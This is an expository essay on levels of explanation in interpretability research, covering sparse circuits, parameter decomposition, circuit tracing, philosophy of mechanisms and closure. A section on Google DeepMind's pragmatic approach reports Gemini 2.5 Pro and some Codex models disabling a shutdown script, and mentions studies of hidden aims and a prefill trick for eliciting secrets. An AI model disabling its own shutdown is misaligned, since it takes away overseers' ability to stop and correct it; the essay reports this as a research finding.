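1. At the opening mark, the first MLP layer computes two values. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that there is one. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
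2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer looks for a position where the detector is active, which is the opening mark. It copies the type from there, and the model outputs the matching mark.

Another circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, shows what Gao means by knowing when something will stop working. The model marks every opening bracket, averages those marks over all the text so far, and takes a high average to mean that one list is inside another. The average falls as the text gets longer, so a long enough nested list should fool the model. This worked even when the whole model was running, not just the circuit. It also worked on ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits nobody had traced. This is better evidence for Gao's argument than the test with two Marys, because few people would think to try a longer list without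 knowing about the average.

Gao compares these circuits with the one for indirect objects. Wang and colleagues' 26 heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. The newer circuits explain behaviour that Gao considers roughly as complex with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and they include the MLPs. The newer test is also stricter, because Gao and colleagues averaged over the whole range of training text. Wang and colleagues averaged over similar sentences, which preserves anything those sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next. But Gao and colleagues trained their models to be easy to interpret, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing model. It is fairer to compare the sparse models with ordinary models that predict text equally well, and the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

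Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so they are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. The essay *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* treats the need to train special models as a drawback worth accepting because it makes the circuits so clean. To try to connect the two kinds of model, the OpenAI team also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark value in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

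Later work has both strengthened and weakened the case for sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results and presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's real computation. Gao and colleagues had already warned that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. If the criticism is right, researchers can understand every weight in a circuit and still be wrong about how the model does the task.

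### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition takes an existing model and splits its weights into parts that do different jobs. Network A, which computes the absolute value of x, is small enough to show the idea. Its four weights, in the order w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂, split into two components:

(1, −1, 1, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, −1, 0, 1)

The component (1, 0, 1, 0) alone produces the output when x is positive, and (0, −1, 0, 1) alone produces it when x is negative. At x = 3, weakening or deleting the component for negative numbers would leave the output at 3. Each component is what these researchers mean by a mechanism.

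Nobody can split a language model by inspection, so researchers train the components. They define a loss, a number that measures how bad a proposed split is, and adjust the components to reduce it. The original version is attribution-based parameter decomposition, from Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Its loss has three parts:

- **Faithfulness** measures how far the sum of the components is from the model's actual weights.
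- **Minimality** measures how much the output changes when the model uses only the few components that seem to matter most for the input.
- **Simplicity** penalises components that use more layers, or more independent directions within a layer, than they need.

The method found the correct components in three toy models whose mechanisms the researchers knew. But every component was as large as the whole model, so the method needed far too much compute to use on real models. It also relied on a rough estimate of which components mattered.

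Stochastic parameter decomposition addresses both problems. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into much smaller pieces called rank-one matrices, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For every piece and every input, a small auxiliary network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

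m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength. A piece with g = 0 can end up at any strength from nothing to full. If the importance scores are right, none of this should change the output. The complete loss is

L = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_all + β₂ L_layer + β₃ Σ|g|^p

L_all measures how much the output changes when the method weakens pieces throughout the model, and L_layer measures the same for one layer at a time. The final term penalises high importance scores, because otherwise the method could score every piece as important. The researchers choose p and the β values, which set how much each term counts.

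Testing random deletions can miss the most damaging combinations. If one piece raises a score by 5 and another lowers it by 5, deleting both changes nothing, so both can look unnecessary, but deleting only one changes the score by 5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a search for the most damaging combination of deletions. It also penalizes pieces that the model uses very often, which discourages a single piece from doing several jobs.

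They applied this version to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed the attention and MLP weights, about 28 million in all, and left out the parts that convert tokens to vectors and back, which hold more than half of the parameters. The method split the decomposed weights into roughly 10,000 working pieces, and the model needed about 205 of them at each position in a text. Many of the pieces had a recognisable role. In the attention layers they typically spanned several heads, which suggests that whole heads, the units in Wang and colleagues' circuit, are not the natural parts. The researchers could also edit the model's predictions about emotions by hand, with predictable results.

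The account is still far from complete. When the model ran on only the pieces rated important, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The search for damaging deletions also succeeded when it ran for long enough. A standard measure of how far the output had moved from the original was 0.8 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, by which point the two no longer resembled each other. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a good decomposition would survive every such attack, but they agree that theirs is not robust to long ones.

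### Tracing circuits through a replacement model

Anthropic's circuit tracing gives up some rigour to work on much larger models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs, using a small number of active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a set of test prompts that excluded easy ones.

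To study one prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model, which corrects the transcoder's errors on that prompt and copies the original model's attention patterns. These corrections guarantee that its output exactly matches the original's, so the match is no evidence that the two models use the same mechanisms. The researchers then graph which features influence which others, remove the least important parts of the graph, and test the rest by suppressing features in the original model to see whether the predicted changes follow.

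Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder with 30 million features, and one of their results concerns two hypotheses that can't be distinguished by the model's behaviour alone. The model correctly answers that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. It might identify Texas as an intermediate step, or it might have memorised the whole answer. Their attribution graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin, along with a more direct route. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

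The other example is a rhyming couplet whose lines end in "grab it" and "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the second line, and changing them at that point changed the last word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and find a rhyme at the end.

These results are better evidence for looking inside a model than for going down to its weights. The researchers distinguished between the hypotheses using features, which are an intermediate description, and didn't explain how individual weights produce those features. Lindsey and colleagues also say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those explanations cover a small fraction of what the model does.

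One reason to go lower is that the method leaves out part of the computation. It adds the transcoder's errors back in without explaining them. It shows what information attention moves but not why, though *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended it to attention patterns. The transcoder may also compute its answers differently from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Such an error could exaggerate the direct route from Dallas to Austin, though it would not invent the Texas step.

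Researchers can avoid the problem by doing without a transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's own MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, so researchers can trace circuits through the neurons directly. According to *ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of graphs of such circuits, Arora's team found much the same two steps, from city to state to capital, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If neurons work this well in general, researchers can go one level below features without needing a longer explanation.

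The three methods differ greatly in the size of the models they have been applied to and in how much of a model they try to explain.

| Method | Scale reached | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | tens of millions of nonzero weights | one task at a time, down to single weights |
| Parameter decomposition | about 28 million weights of a 67-million-parameter model | the attention and MLP weights, approximately |
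| Circuit tracing | Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B | one prompt at a time, in features or neurons |

Gao and colleagues say it is still hard to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The most detailed explanations therefore come from models much smaller than the ones people use.

### The problem of hidden structure

Gao admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he and his colleagues can devise. One such test would replace a model's real activations with ones predicted from a written explanation of each feature, and check that the model works as well as before. Researchers have to use weaker tests to see any progress. Gao takes this as a sign that there is plenty left to achieve, but he thinks few people want to write papers that use harder tests, because a result that passes one may look no more impressive than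 an older result that passed an easier test.

One critic who replied to Gao's essay argues that full understanding is impossible in principle. A person can't hold everything about a model in mind, because models absorb a huge amount of detail about the world. Full understanding might instead mean being able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But to be sure of an answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which would require accounting for the whole model. Gao could settle for answers that are more reliable than those from other methods. The critic is less hopeful about that than before, pointing out that models have parts that compensate for damage and parts that work against the right answer. The critic also finds it unclear why anyone would still call the project ambitious if it settled for that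 goal.

If studying a network at a lower level gives more reliable answers, that is a reason to do it, whatever the research is called. The critic wants most of this research to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to future systems.

The worry about hidden structure is more serious. The ambitious side can partly answer it by limiting where such structure could be. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A researcher can inspect the other 32. In an ordinary model, where nearly every weight is nonzero, there would be far too many connections to inspect. Bushnaq and colleagues' search for damaging deletions does something similar automatically, since any combination of deletions that breaks the explanation reveals something the explanation left out.

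So far this works only on a small scale. The main components of the bracket circuit already have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and other parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Gao hopes that patterns found in small models will recur in larger ones, so that an interpretable GPT-1 would help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2. His team also accepts that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which experiments on small models can't rule out.

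### Three claims about reaching the lowest level

People who say that an explanation must reach the lowest level may mean any of three things, and objections to one often don't refute the others.

The most modest claim is that researchers must study the lowest level. Olah holds this view because he wants a way to check higher-level claims. It allows most of the work to happen at higher levels, and is compatible with the "staircases" between levels that Zou and colleagues endorse. The dog-head example and the bracket circuit, which revealed a weakness in ordinary models too, both support it. Neither shows that every higher-level claim needs such a check.

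A stronger claim is that researchers must explain the base completely. Gao makes this a goal but allows that it may be impossible. Parameter decomposition has the same goal, because its components must add up to all the weights. Olah moves towards the claim when he discusses safety. He would like to establish that a model will never lie, and speculates that this might require a complete list of its features. The problem of hidden structure is an objection to the stronger claim.

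Hardly anyone in this debate holds the last claim, that the final explanation must be stated in terms of weights. Braun and colleagues say that even a neuron-by-neuron account would be accurate but needlessly long, and they want to map the weights to understandable algorithms. The OpenAI team shows every connection in the quotation-mark circuit, but explains the circuit as a detector, a record of the quotation mark's type and a copying step. Fodor's argument about money counts against this claim but not against studying lower levels, since he expected scientists to explain exceptions to higher-level laws one level down.

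## The case that the purpose decides the level

Biologists explain the same organism at many levels and have never settled on one level where every explanation should end. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers should likewise choose a level to suit each purpose. They draw on an account of mechanisms that philosophers developed by studying explanations in biology.

### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

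*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities are parts, such as molecules, and the activities are what the parts do, such as binding to or repelling one another. Scientists explain a change by describing the parts and activities that produce it, ideally with no gaps between start and finish.

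An activity at one level often has a mechanism of its own. The way one nerve cell signals to another is an example:

1. **The signal between cells.** An electrical signal reaches the end of one neuron, which releases molecules called neurotransmitters. These drift across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the next neuron and change its voltage.
2. **The voltage change in the first cell.** At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. When the signal arrives, channels in the membrane open and positively charged sodium ions flow in, until the inside is about 50 millivolts positive.
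3. **The channel.** A sodium channel is a protein, and one part of it is a corkscrew that carries positive charges. The arriving signal repels those charges, so the corkscrew turns and a pore opens. Other parts of the protein then fold into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium.

A physicist could add a fourth step about the quantum mechanics of the protein's chemical bonds, but biologists rarely go that far. Machamer and colleagues say that explanations "bottom out" in parts and activities that researchers in a field regard as unproblematic. The stopping point depends on the field, so someone who studies animal behaviour may stop well above the channel, where a molecular biologist may start. It can also move down if researchers run into a problem they can only solve at a lower level.

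Machamer and colleagues think that biologists need the higher levels to understand the lower ones, as well as the reverse. Someone who knew only how the channel opens, for example, would not know that it helps to send a signal.

A neural network can be taken apart in the same way. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), use an example from Olah's team, who studied an image classifier called InceptionV1:

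1. **The classifier.** It recognises objects by combining detectors for simpler things, such as curves.
2. **The curve circuit.** About 50,000 parameters in five early layers detect curves. Neurons that respond to simple edges feed neurons that respond to rough line segments. Those feed detectors for lines and slight curves, which feed the curve detectors.
3. **A single neuron.** It takes a weighted sum of the values in a small patch of its input. The weights determine which pattern produces a high total.

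Interpretability researchers stop there and don't ask how the chip multiplies.

Olah's team also used artificial images to test whether the neurons detected curves in general or only a few particular curved objects. The neurons responded to curves whatever their colour or fill. One of the team then built a copy of the circuit by choosing its weights by hand, and the copy responded to images much as the original did. Building it meant working at the lowest level, since every weight needed a value, but the researcher could choose those values from an account of the circuit only a few sentences long.

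### Parts of a whole and descriptions of a whole

Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, point out that levels of this kind exist only within a particular mechanism. A sodium channel is at a lower level than a nerve signal because it is a working part of what produces the signal. But the levels in a star don't correspond to those in a starfish. Similarly, there is no answer to whether a curve detector in an image classifier is at a higher or lower level than an attention head in a language model.

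They also distinguish the relation between a whole and its parts from the relation between two descriptions of the same whole. David Marr's three levels, which come from neuroscience, are descriptions of the same whole. Each describes the entire cash register, while a gear is only a part of it.

People who argue about levels in neural networks are often talking about two relations at once. A researcher who goes from a circuit to its neurons is going from a whole to its parts, like a biologist who goes from a nerve signal to an ion channel. A researcher who goes from a layer's neurons to its features is describing the same activations with different variables. Biologists' habits are good evidence that people can study wholes and parts without treating either as more real, but weaker evidence about how to choose between rival lists of parts for the same layer.

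### Whether networks have joints

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints". In their view, reverse engineering begins by splitting the network into parts, and a bad split hampers the later steps of working out what each part does and testing those explanations.

The obvious parts of a network have not worked well as units of analysis. Neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic. Layers seem too coarse, and some representations may be spread across more than one. Sparse autoencoders avoid some of these problems, but the features they find depend on their training text. Autoencoders trained on chats had a good feature for refusing harmful requests, which those trained on general text usually lacked.

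Sharkey and colleagues also object that sparse autoencoders split up activations, while the mechanisms are in the weights that act on those activations. After finding the features, researchers still have to work out how the network computes them. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this problem.

Williams and colleagues reject the metaphor of carving a network at its joints because it suggests that a network has one natural set of parts, whatever anyone wants to explain. They regard a decomposition as a tool, to be judged by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. Researchers who want to detect deception might need different parts from researchers who want to know why a model generalises well. This position, called explanatory pluralism, holds that scientists often need several models of the same thing for different aims and can't always reduce them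 to one. Williams and colleagues see work on causal abstraction, which relates high-level and low-level descriptions of a network, as a step towards pluralism.

The two papers' positions are closer than the argument about joints suggests. Sharkey and colleagues also judge understanding by its usefulness. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. They also allow that superposition, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, may prove useful without being true. The remaining disagreement is over whether a single decomposition would serve most purposes, which researchers can only find out by trying.

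A network may also have no intermediate decomposition that serves any purpose well. Povich and Craver retell a parable by the economist Herbert Simon about two watchmakers. Tempus builds each watch in one go and loses all her work on it when someone interrupts her. Hora first builds small stable units and then joins them, so an interruption destroys only the unit she is working on. Simon concluded that evolved systems probably consist of units with many connections inside them and few between them. Such a system has natural places to divide it. But Povich and Craver note that a uniform network of simple nodes may have no such units, in which case no level of description between the single node and the whole network would be useful.

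Training a neural network is not much like making a watch while being interrupted, so the watchmaking parable gives little reason to expect units in a network. The evidence from real models is mixed. OpenAI's researchers found a quotation-mark circuit with few connections to the rest of its model, but they had trained the whole model to have few connections. If an ordinary model turned out to have no such units, needing an intermediate description for some purpose would not guarantee that a good one existed.

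### How much of the system a purpose requires

Kästner and Crook agree that the purpose matters. They call a system opaque when someone lacks knowledge of the elements relevant to their goals, so a model can be opaque to a safety inspector and clear enough to a casual user. But they think one important purpose, making AI safe in situations nobody has tested, requires knowledge of the system's functional organisation (which parts matter and how they work together), not just a collection of separate methods that each answer one question.

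One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A saliency map would have highlighted the label but not explained why the model relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words. This finding made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict.

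Kästner and Crook recommend a strategy from the life sciences. Researchers split a capacity into smaller ones, look for the part of the system responsible for each, intervene to check, and combine the results into an account with several levels. They think no single interpretability method is enough, just as an EEG measures the brain's electrical activity but can't show its structure. Williams and colleagues would add careful studies of behaviour, because unusual errors can reveal which procedure a model is following.

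An account of the whole system doesn't have to include every detail. Kästner and Crook write that researchers can get important benefits without explaining a model "all the way down" to its parameters, and that fairly abstract descriptions will often do. The explanation of CLIP's mistake supports this, since it goes down to neurons but not to individual weights. Kästner and Crook also accept that this kind of research is expensive and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

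### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view for practical reasons. Wiblin interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, in July 2025 and suggested in his introduction that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people get by, provided that other techniques fill the gaps. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks and would work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, using whatever methods solve them. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work this way.

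A project usually starts from a goal that would help with future systems, which the team calls a North Star. For example, the goal might be to find hidden aims in powerful models. Researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on a model that exists today. In this case, one group trains a model to have a secret aim, and another group tries to discover the aim without being told what it is. The team warns that a proxy can mislead. In one such exercise, the researchers had access to the training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever text search.

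The other main rule is to try the simplest method first. The team applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes appeared to resist being switched off. While working through maths problems on a computer, the model was warned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the reasoning the model wrote before acting and found that it was treating its instructions as conflicting, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

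This high-level explanation was good enough for the model Google DeepMind's researchers had studied, but it did not cover every model that behaved similarly. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally disabled the script even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind researchers could only guess why, because they had no access to the internals of those models.

The team gives several reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse engineering is still far out of reach:

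- Superposition makes features hard to separate, especially when they are spread over several layers.
- Models now write long chains of reasoning, hold conversations and use software tools, so the procedure to be explained extends over many runs of the network.
- Sparse autoencoders and similar methods leave a large error, which shows no sign of going away.
- When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret.
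- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to compete with the most capable ones.

The team presents these as reasons to expect slow progress, not as proof that ambitious reverse engineering is impossible. It considers this approach one bet among several, to be judged like any other method by whether it helps with a task. It also no longer believes that looking inside a model is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour, because either can mislead a careless researcher.

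### Which purposes force a low level

If the purpose decides the level, some purposes should require a low one. The examples so far suggest which.

| Purpose | Example | How low the researchers went |
|---|---|---|
| Find out why a model did something | Gemini and the shutdown script | prompts and written reasoning |
| Find out which of two procedures produced an answer | Claude 3.5 Haiku naming the capital of the state containing Dallas | features |
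| Explain a surprising kind of error | CLIP and the labelled apple | neurons |
| Find an error that nobody had thought to look for | the circuit that averages over opening brackets and fails on long lists | single channels and the connections between them |
| Rebuild a part by hand | the curve circuit | every weight |

Researchers went lower when they wanted to know about inputs that nobody had tried, or to reproduce the computation. For most rows, however, the table shows only that the level used was low enough, and a higher one might also have worked. For example, researchers could have found the problem with long lists by testing many lists. Only rebuilding a part strictly requires the values of the weights, though a guarantee that a model has no harmful hidden structure may require them too.

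Naming the purpose also doesn't settle the main dispute, because the two sides share a purpose and disagree about which level would achieve it. Gao, Hendrycks and Hiscott all want to make AI safe, but Gao would go down to circuits, while Hendrycks and Hiscott would mostly stay with representations.

If a question is precise enough, the facts can determine the right level. Povich and Craver ask what makes a nerve cell release neurotransmitters. Raising the membrane's voltage makes release much more likely, while rearranging the ions and channels makes no difference unless it changes the voltage. The right level for that question is therefore the voltage, whoever is asking. Someone designing a drug to block sodium channels has a different question and needs to know about the channels. "How do we make this model safe?" is too vague to determine a level, but "Will it still refuse this request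 in another language?" might be precise enough.

The idea of bottoming out is also harder to apply to neural networks. Biologists can take molecules for granted partly because chemists have studied them thoroughly, but no neighbouring science has done the same for features. Machamer and colleagues distinguish a schema, which omits details that someone could fill in, from a sketch, which has gaps that nobody yet knows how to fill. The short account of the curve circuit is a schema, because researchers could turn it back into weights. An account that says only that a model has an honesty direction, and that adding it makes the model more honest, is a sketch. A sketch may be adequate for steering, but when it fails, its users can't look up the missing details.

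Research on how cells make proteins shows what can go wrong when each group stops at the parts that interest it. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of the process that focused on the supply of energy and had no step for putting amino acids, the components of proteins, in the right order. In 1954 the molecular biologist James Watson proposed that amino acids were ordered by fitting into differently shaped holes in a molecule of RNA. His idea suited its purpose and was easy to understand, but it was wrong. Most of a cell's RNA turned out to be very similar across species, so it was unlikely to have holes that could produce such different proteins. The correct mechanism included parts from both fields. Researchers can use their purpose to decide what to explain, but they still need evidence that their explanation is true.

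### Whether the metric replaces the understanding

Some critics want the pragmatic programme to produce more understanding. One commenter on the announcement argued that nobody can predict the benefits of the most important discoveries. In the commenter's view, Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained how their theories would change the world before they had thought of them, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that would produce benefits within ten years. Google DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects that too many already do, because they enjoy that work most.

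*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (Yogesh, 2026) makes a more specific objection. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to track both what researchers learn about a model and how much they improve some measure of its behaviour, but Yogesh fears that in practice only the improvement will count. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, and the results have to compete with black-box methods, such as better prompts, that don't require that work. The research that survives would then be whatever beat the black-box methods, whether or not anyone learned anything from it. Yogesh wants researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the measure.

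Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. The method trains a language model to translate activations into ordinary text. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the text, and that the text may describe things the activation doesn't contain. Yogesh concludes that the method may fail by both standards, since it doesn't reveal a mechanism and its text may describe thoughts the model never had.

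The pragmatists have a good answer to part of this. A proxy task can test understanding, as the search for a hidden aim does. Researchers can also test their understanding by predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, then making the change. A translator that invents thoughts should do badly on such tests if the researchers know the right answer, so a better task may fix the problem in Yogesh's example. When a prompt solves the problem as well as an analysis of activations does, the pragmatists can say that the analysis was unnecessary for that purpose. They accept complicated methods, including full reverse engineering, if those methods can be shown to work better.

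Their answer is less convincing when the benefit of understanding lies in the future. One simple way to uncover a model's secrets is to begin its reply with words such as "My secret is" and let it continue. This works well on current models and could easily beat a circuit-based method. Another commenter on the announcement pointed out that more capable models will probably learn to recognise the trick, so a comparison on today's models could favour the method that will fail first. The commenter suggested teaching a current model about the trick and repeating the comparison. Nanda replied that he preferred to study problems that arise naturally in real models, though he supported building special models to test one specific thing.

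## Whether dependence on the lower level leaves room for complete laws above it

The argument for stopping at a higher level depends on closure, the premise that the omitted details don't affect what people want to predict or control. Supervenience can't establish closure because it is too easy to satisfy.

### Useless facts supervene too

Any number or label calculated from a network's activations supervenes on them. This includes a probe's estimate of honesty, but also a label for whether the third decimal digit of the 400th neuron's activation is even, which would not help anyone predict or control anything.

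Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, say that levels defined only by supervenience are easy to create. Leaving out any set of details, however arbitrary, creates one, and so does rounding a measurement. They think a level of explanation must also let people identify a distinct class of questions to answer.

A language model's lower-level state often fixes only the probabilities of outcomes, because the software usually picks the next token at random from the model's probabilities. Zhang (2025), in *What is Stochastic Supervenience?*, extends the definition of supervenience to such cases by requiring that the same lower-level state always give the same probabilities, not the same outcome. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had already called the idea "clearly coherent". The extended definition still allows useless higher-level facts, and Zhang uses separate measures to judge whether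 a higher level is worth having.

### Four states in two groups

A system with four states can show what supervenience leaves open. Its states are grouped as A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}, and it may change state at each step. Two versions of the system differ in how states 1 and 2 behave, but in both versions states 3 and 4 behave alike.

| Version | Chance that state 1 moves to B | Chance that state 2 moves to B | Forecast for a system in A |
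|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mismatched | 0.1 | 0.7 | between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the mix |

The state determines the group in both versions. In the matched system, someone who knows only that the system is in A can forecast the next group as well as someone who knows the exact state. In the mismatched system, the forecast depends on how often a system in A is in state 1 rather than state 2. The chance of moving to B is 0.4 if systems in A are split evenly between the two states, and 0.16 if nine in ten are in state 1.

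The mix can also change by itself. Imagine 1,000 mismatched systems, half in state 1 and half in state 2, where any system that stays in A keeps its state. At the first step 400 (40%) leave, mostly from state 2. Of the 600 that remain, 450 are in state 1, so only 25% leave at the next step, and 16% at the step after that. An observer who saw only the groups would need a law that took account of how long each system had been in A. The higher-level theory is therefore more complicated than the lower-level one, which needs only two fixed probabilities.

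Control has the same problem. Setting the system to A has one definite effect in the matched system, but in the mismatched system it can produce a 10% or a 70% chance of moving to B, depending on which state within A the person chooses.

### Informational, causal and computational closure

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give a mathematical account of what the mismatched system lacks. They write X for the lower-level process and Z for the higher-level one, so here X records the states and Z records the groups. They measure prediction by mutual information, I(P; Q), which is the number of bits by which knowing P reduces uncertainty about Q. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. They define three kinds of closure:

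- Informational closure concerns prediction. It holds when I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z), however far ahead the forecast goes. Someone who knows the higher-level history then gains nothing from the lower-level one.
- Causal closure concerns control. Sort the lower-level histories into classes that give the same forecast for Z, and call these classes U. Then sort the higher-level histories in the same way, and call those classes E′. The level is causally closed if U and E′ correspond one to one, so that every lower-level difference that matters to Z shows up in Z.
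- Computational closure concerns the procedure that the system follows. Sort the lower-level histories by their forecasts for X itself, and call these classes E. The level is computationally closed if E′ = f(E) for some rule f, which means that the best model of the higher level is a simplified version of the best model of the lower one.

In the matched system, someone who knows the current group is A has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the next group, and learning the exact state doesn't reduce it. In the mismatched system with an even mix, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits, and learning the exact state reduces it to 0.68 bits on average. The difference of about 0.3 bits measures how far the level is from closure at that step.

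Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. Their proof relies on U making only the distinctions needed to preserve all the lower level's information about Z's future, so a higher-level history that is just as informative must make them too. They also prove that informational closure implies computational closure if the grouping depends only on the current state.

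The reverse is false, as they show with another system of four states in the groups A and B. States 1 and 3 always lead to A, and states 2 and 4 always lead to B, with an even chance of either member of the group. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of groups looks the same as fair coin tosses. The model of a fair coin is so simple that it trivially counts as a simplified version of the lower-level model, so the higher level is computationally closed. But someone who can see the states can predict the next group perfectly, so the higher level lacks one bit of information about it. An observer who recorded only the groups would never discover this, which supports Olah's case for checking higher-level claims against a lower level.

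A closed level can also be useless. A description that puts every state in the same group predicts its own future perfectly, because the system can't leave the group. Rosas and colleagues identify such cases by checking whether the best model of the higher level does any computation. People who want to predict or control a network also need the description to include the behaviour they care about.

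If a level isn't closed, the classes U show which distinctions would close it. In the mismatched system, an observer has to separate state 1 from state 2 but can leave 3 and 4 together. So if a description in features or dispositions fails, researchers may only have to add some of the missing distinctions rather than go down to the weights. It is unknown how many they would need for honesty or refusal in a large language model.

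Mathematicians call a system like the matched one strongly lumpable, because forecasts based on its groups are right whatever the starting mix of states. Rosas and colleagues describe lumpability as "the exception and not the rule", so there is no reason to expect an arbitrary grouping to work.

### A network whose memories form a closed level

One of Rosas and colleagues' case studies is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that stores patterns and later retrieves them. Each of its n neurons is either on (+1) or off (−1). To store a set of patterns, its designer gives the connection between neurons i and j the weight

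w_ij = (1/n) Σ p_i p_j

where p_i is the value of neuron i in a pattern and the sum runs over all the patterns. At each step, neuron j adds up its weighted inputs to get a total, h_j. The higher the total, the more likely the neuron is to be on next.

The higher-level description leaves out the individual neurons and records only how closely the network's state X matches each pattern:

Z = (1/n) Σ p_i X_i

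This sum runs over the neurons. Z is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for the exact opposite and about 0 when the state and the pattern are unrelated. Substituting the weights into the formula for the total gives

h_j = Σ p_j Z

where the sum again runs over the patterns. The matches therefore determine every neuron's chance of being on next, and so they also determine the chances of each possible set of matches at the next step. The level is closed. If a network of 1,000 neurons stores five patterns, five numbers predict the next matches as well as all 1,000 neuron states do.

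A network with four neurons and one stored pattern, (1, 1, −1, −1), is small enough to check by hand. The states (1, 1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1, −1) each differ from the pattern in one neuron, so both have Z = 0.5. In both, the four neurons' totals are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network behaves the same way at the next step. If the connection from neuron 1 to neuron 4 is cut, neuron 4's total becomes −0.25 in the first state and −0.75 in the second. Z is still 0.5 in both, so it no longer determines the totals, and closure fails.

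We can prove that the level is closed only because we know the weights. The network's designer also built those weights from the patterns, so it is unsurprising that the patterns are enough to describe it. Training does not guarantee that a transformer can be described in a similar way. Rosas and colleagues also warn that their method is hard to apply to data from large systems, because the number of classes to estimate may be huge.

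### What closure would mean in a transformer

To ask whether a description of a transformer is closed, one first has to say which step it should predict.

| Step | The description is closed if |
|---|---|
| From one layer to the next | the readings at one layer fix the readings at the next |
| From a layer to the output | the readings fix the probability of a behaviour, such as refusal |
| From one turn of a conversation to the next | the model's disposition now, together with the new text, fixes its later disposition |

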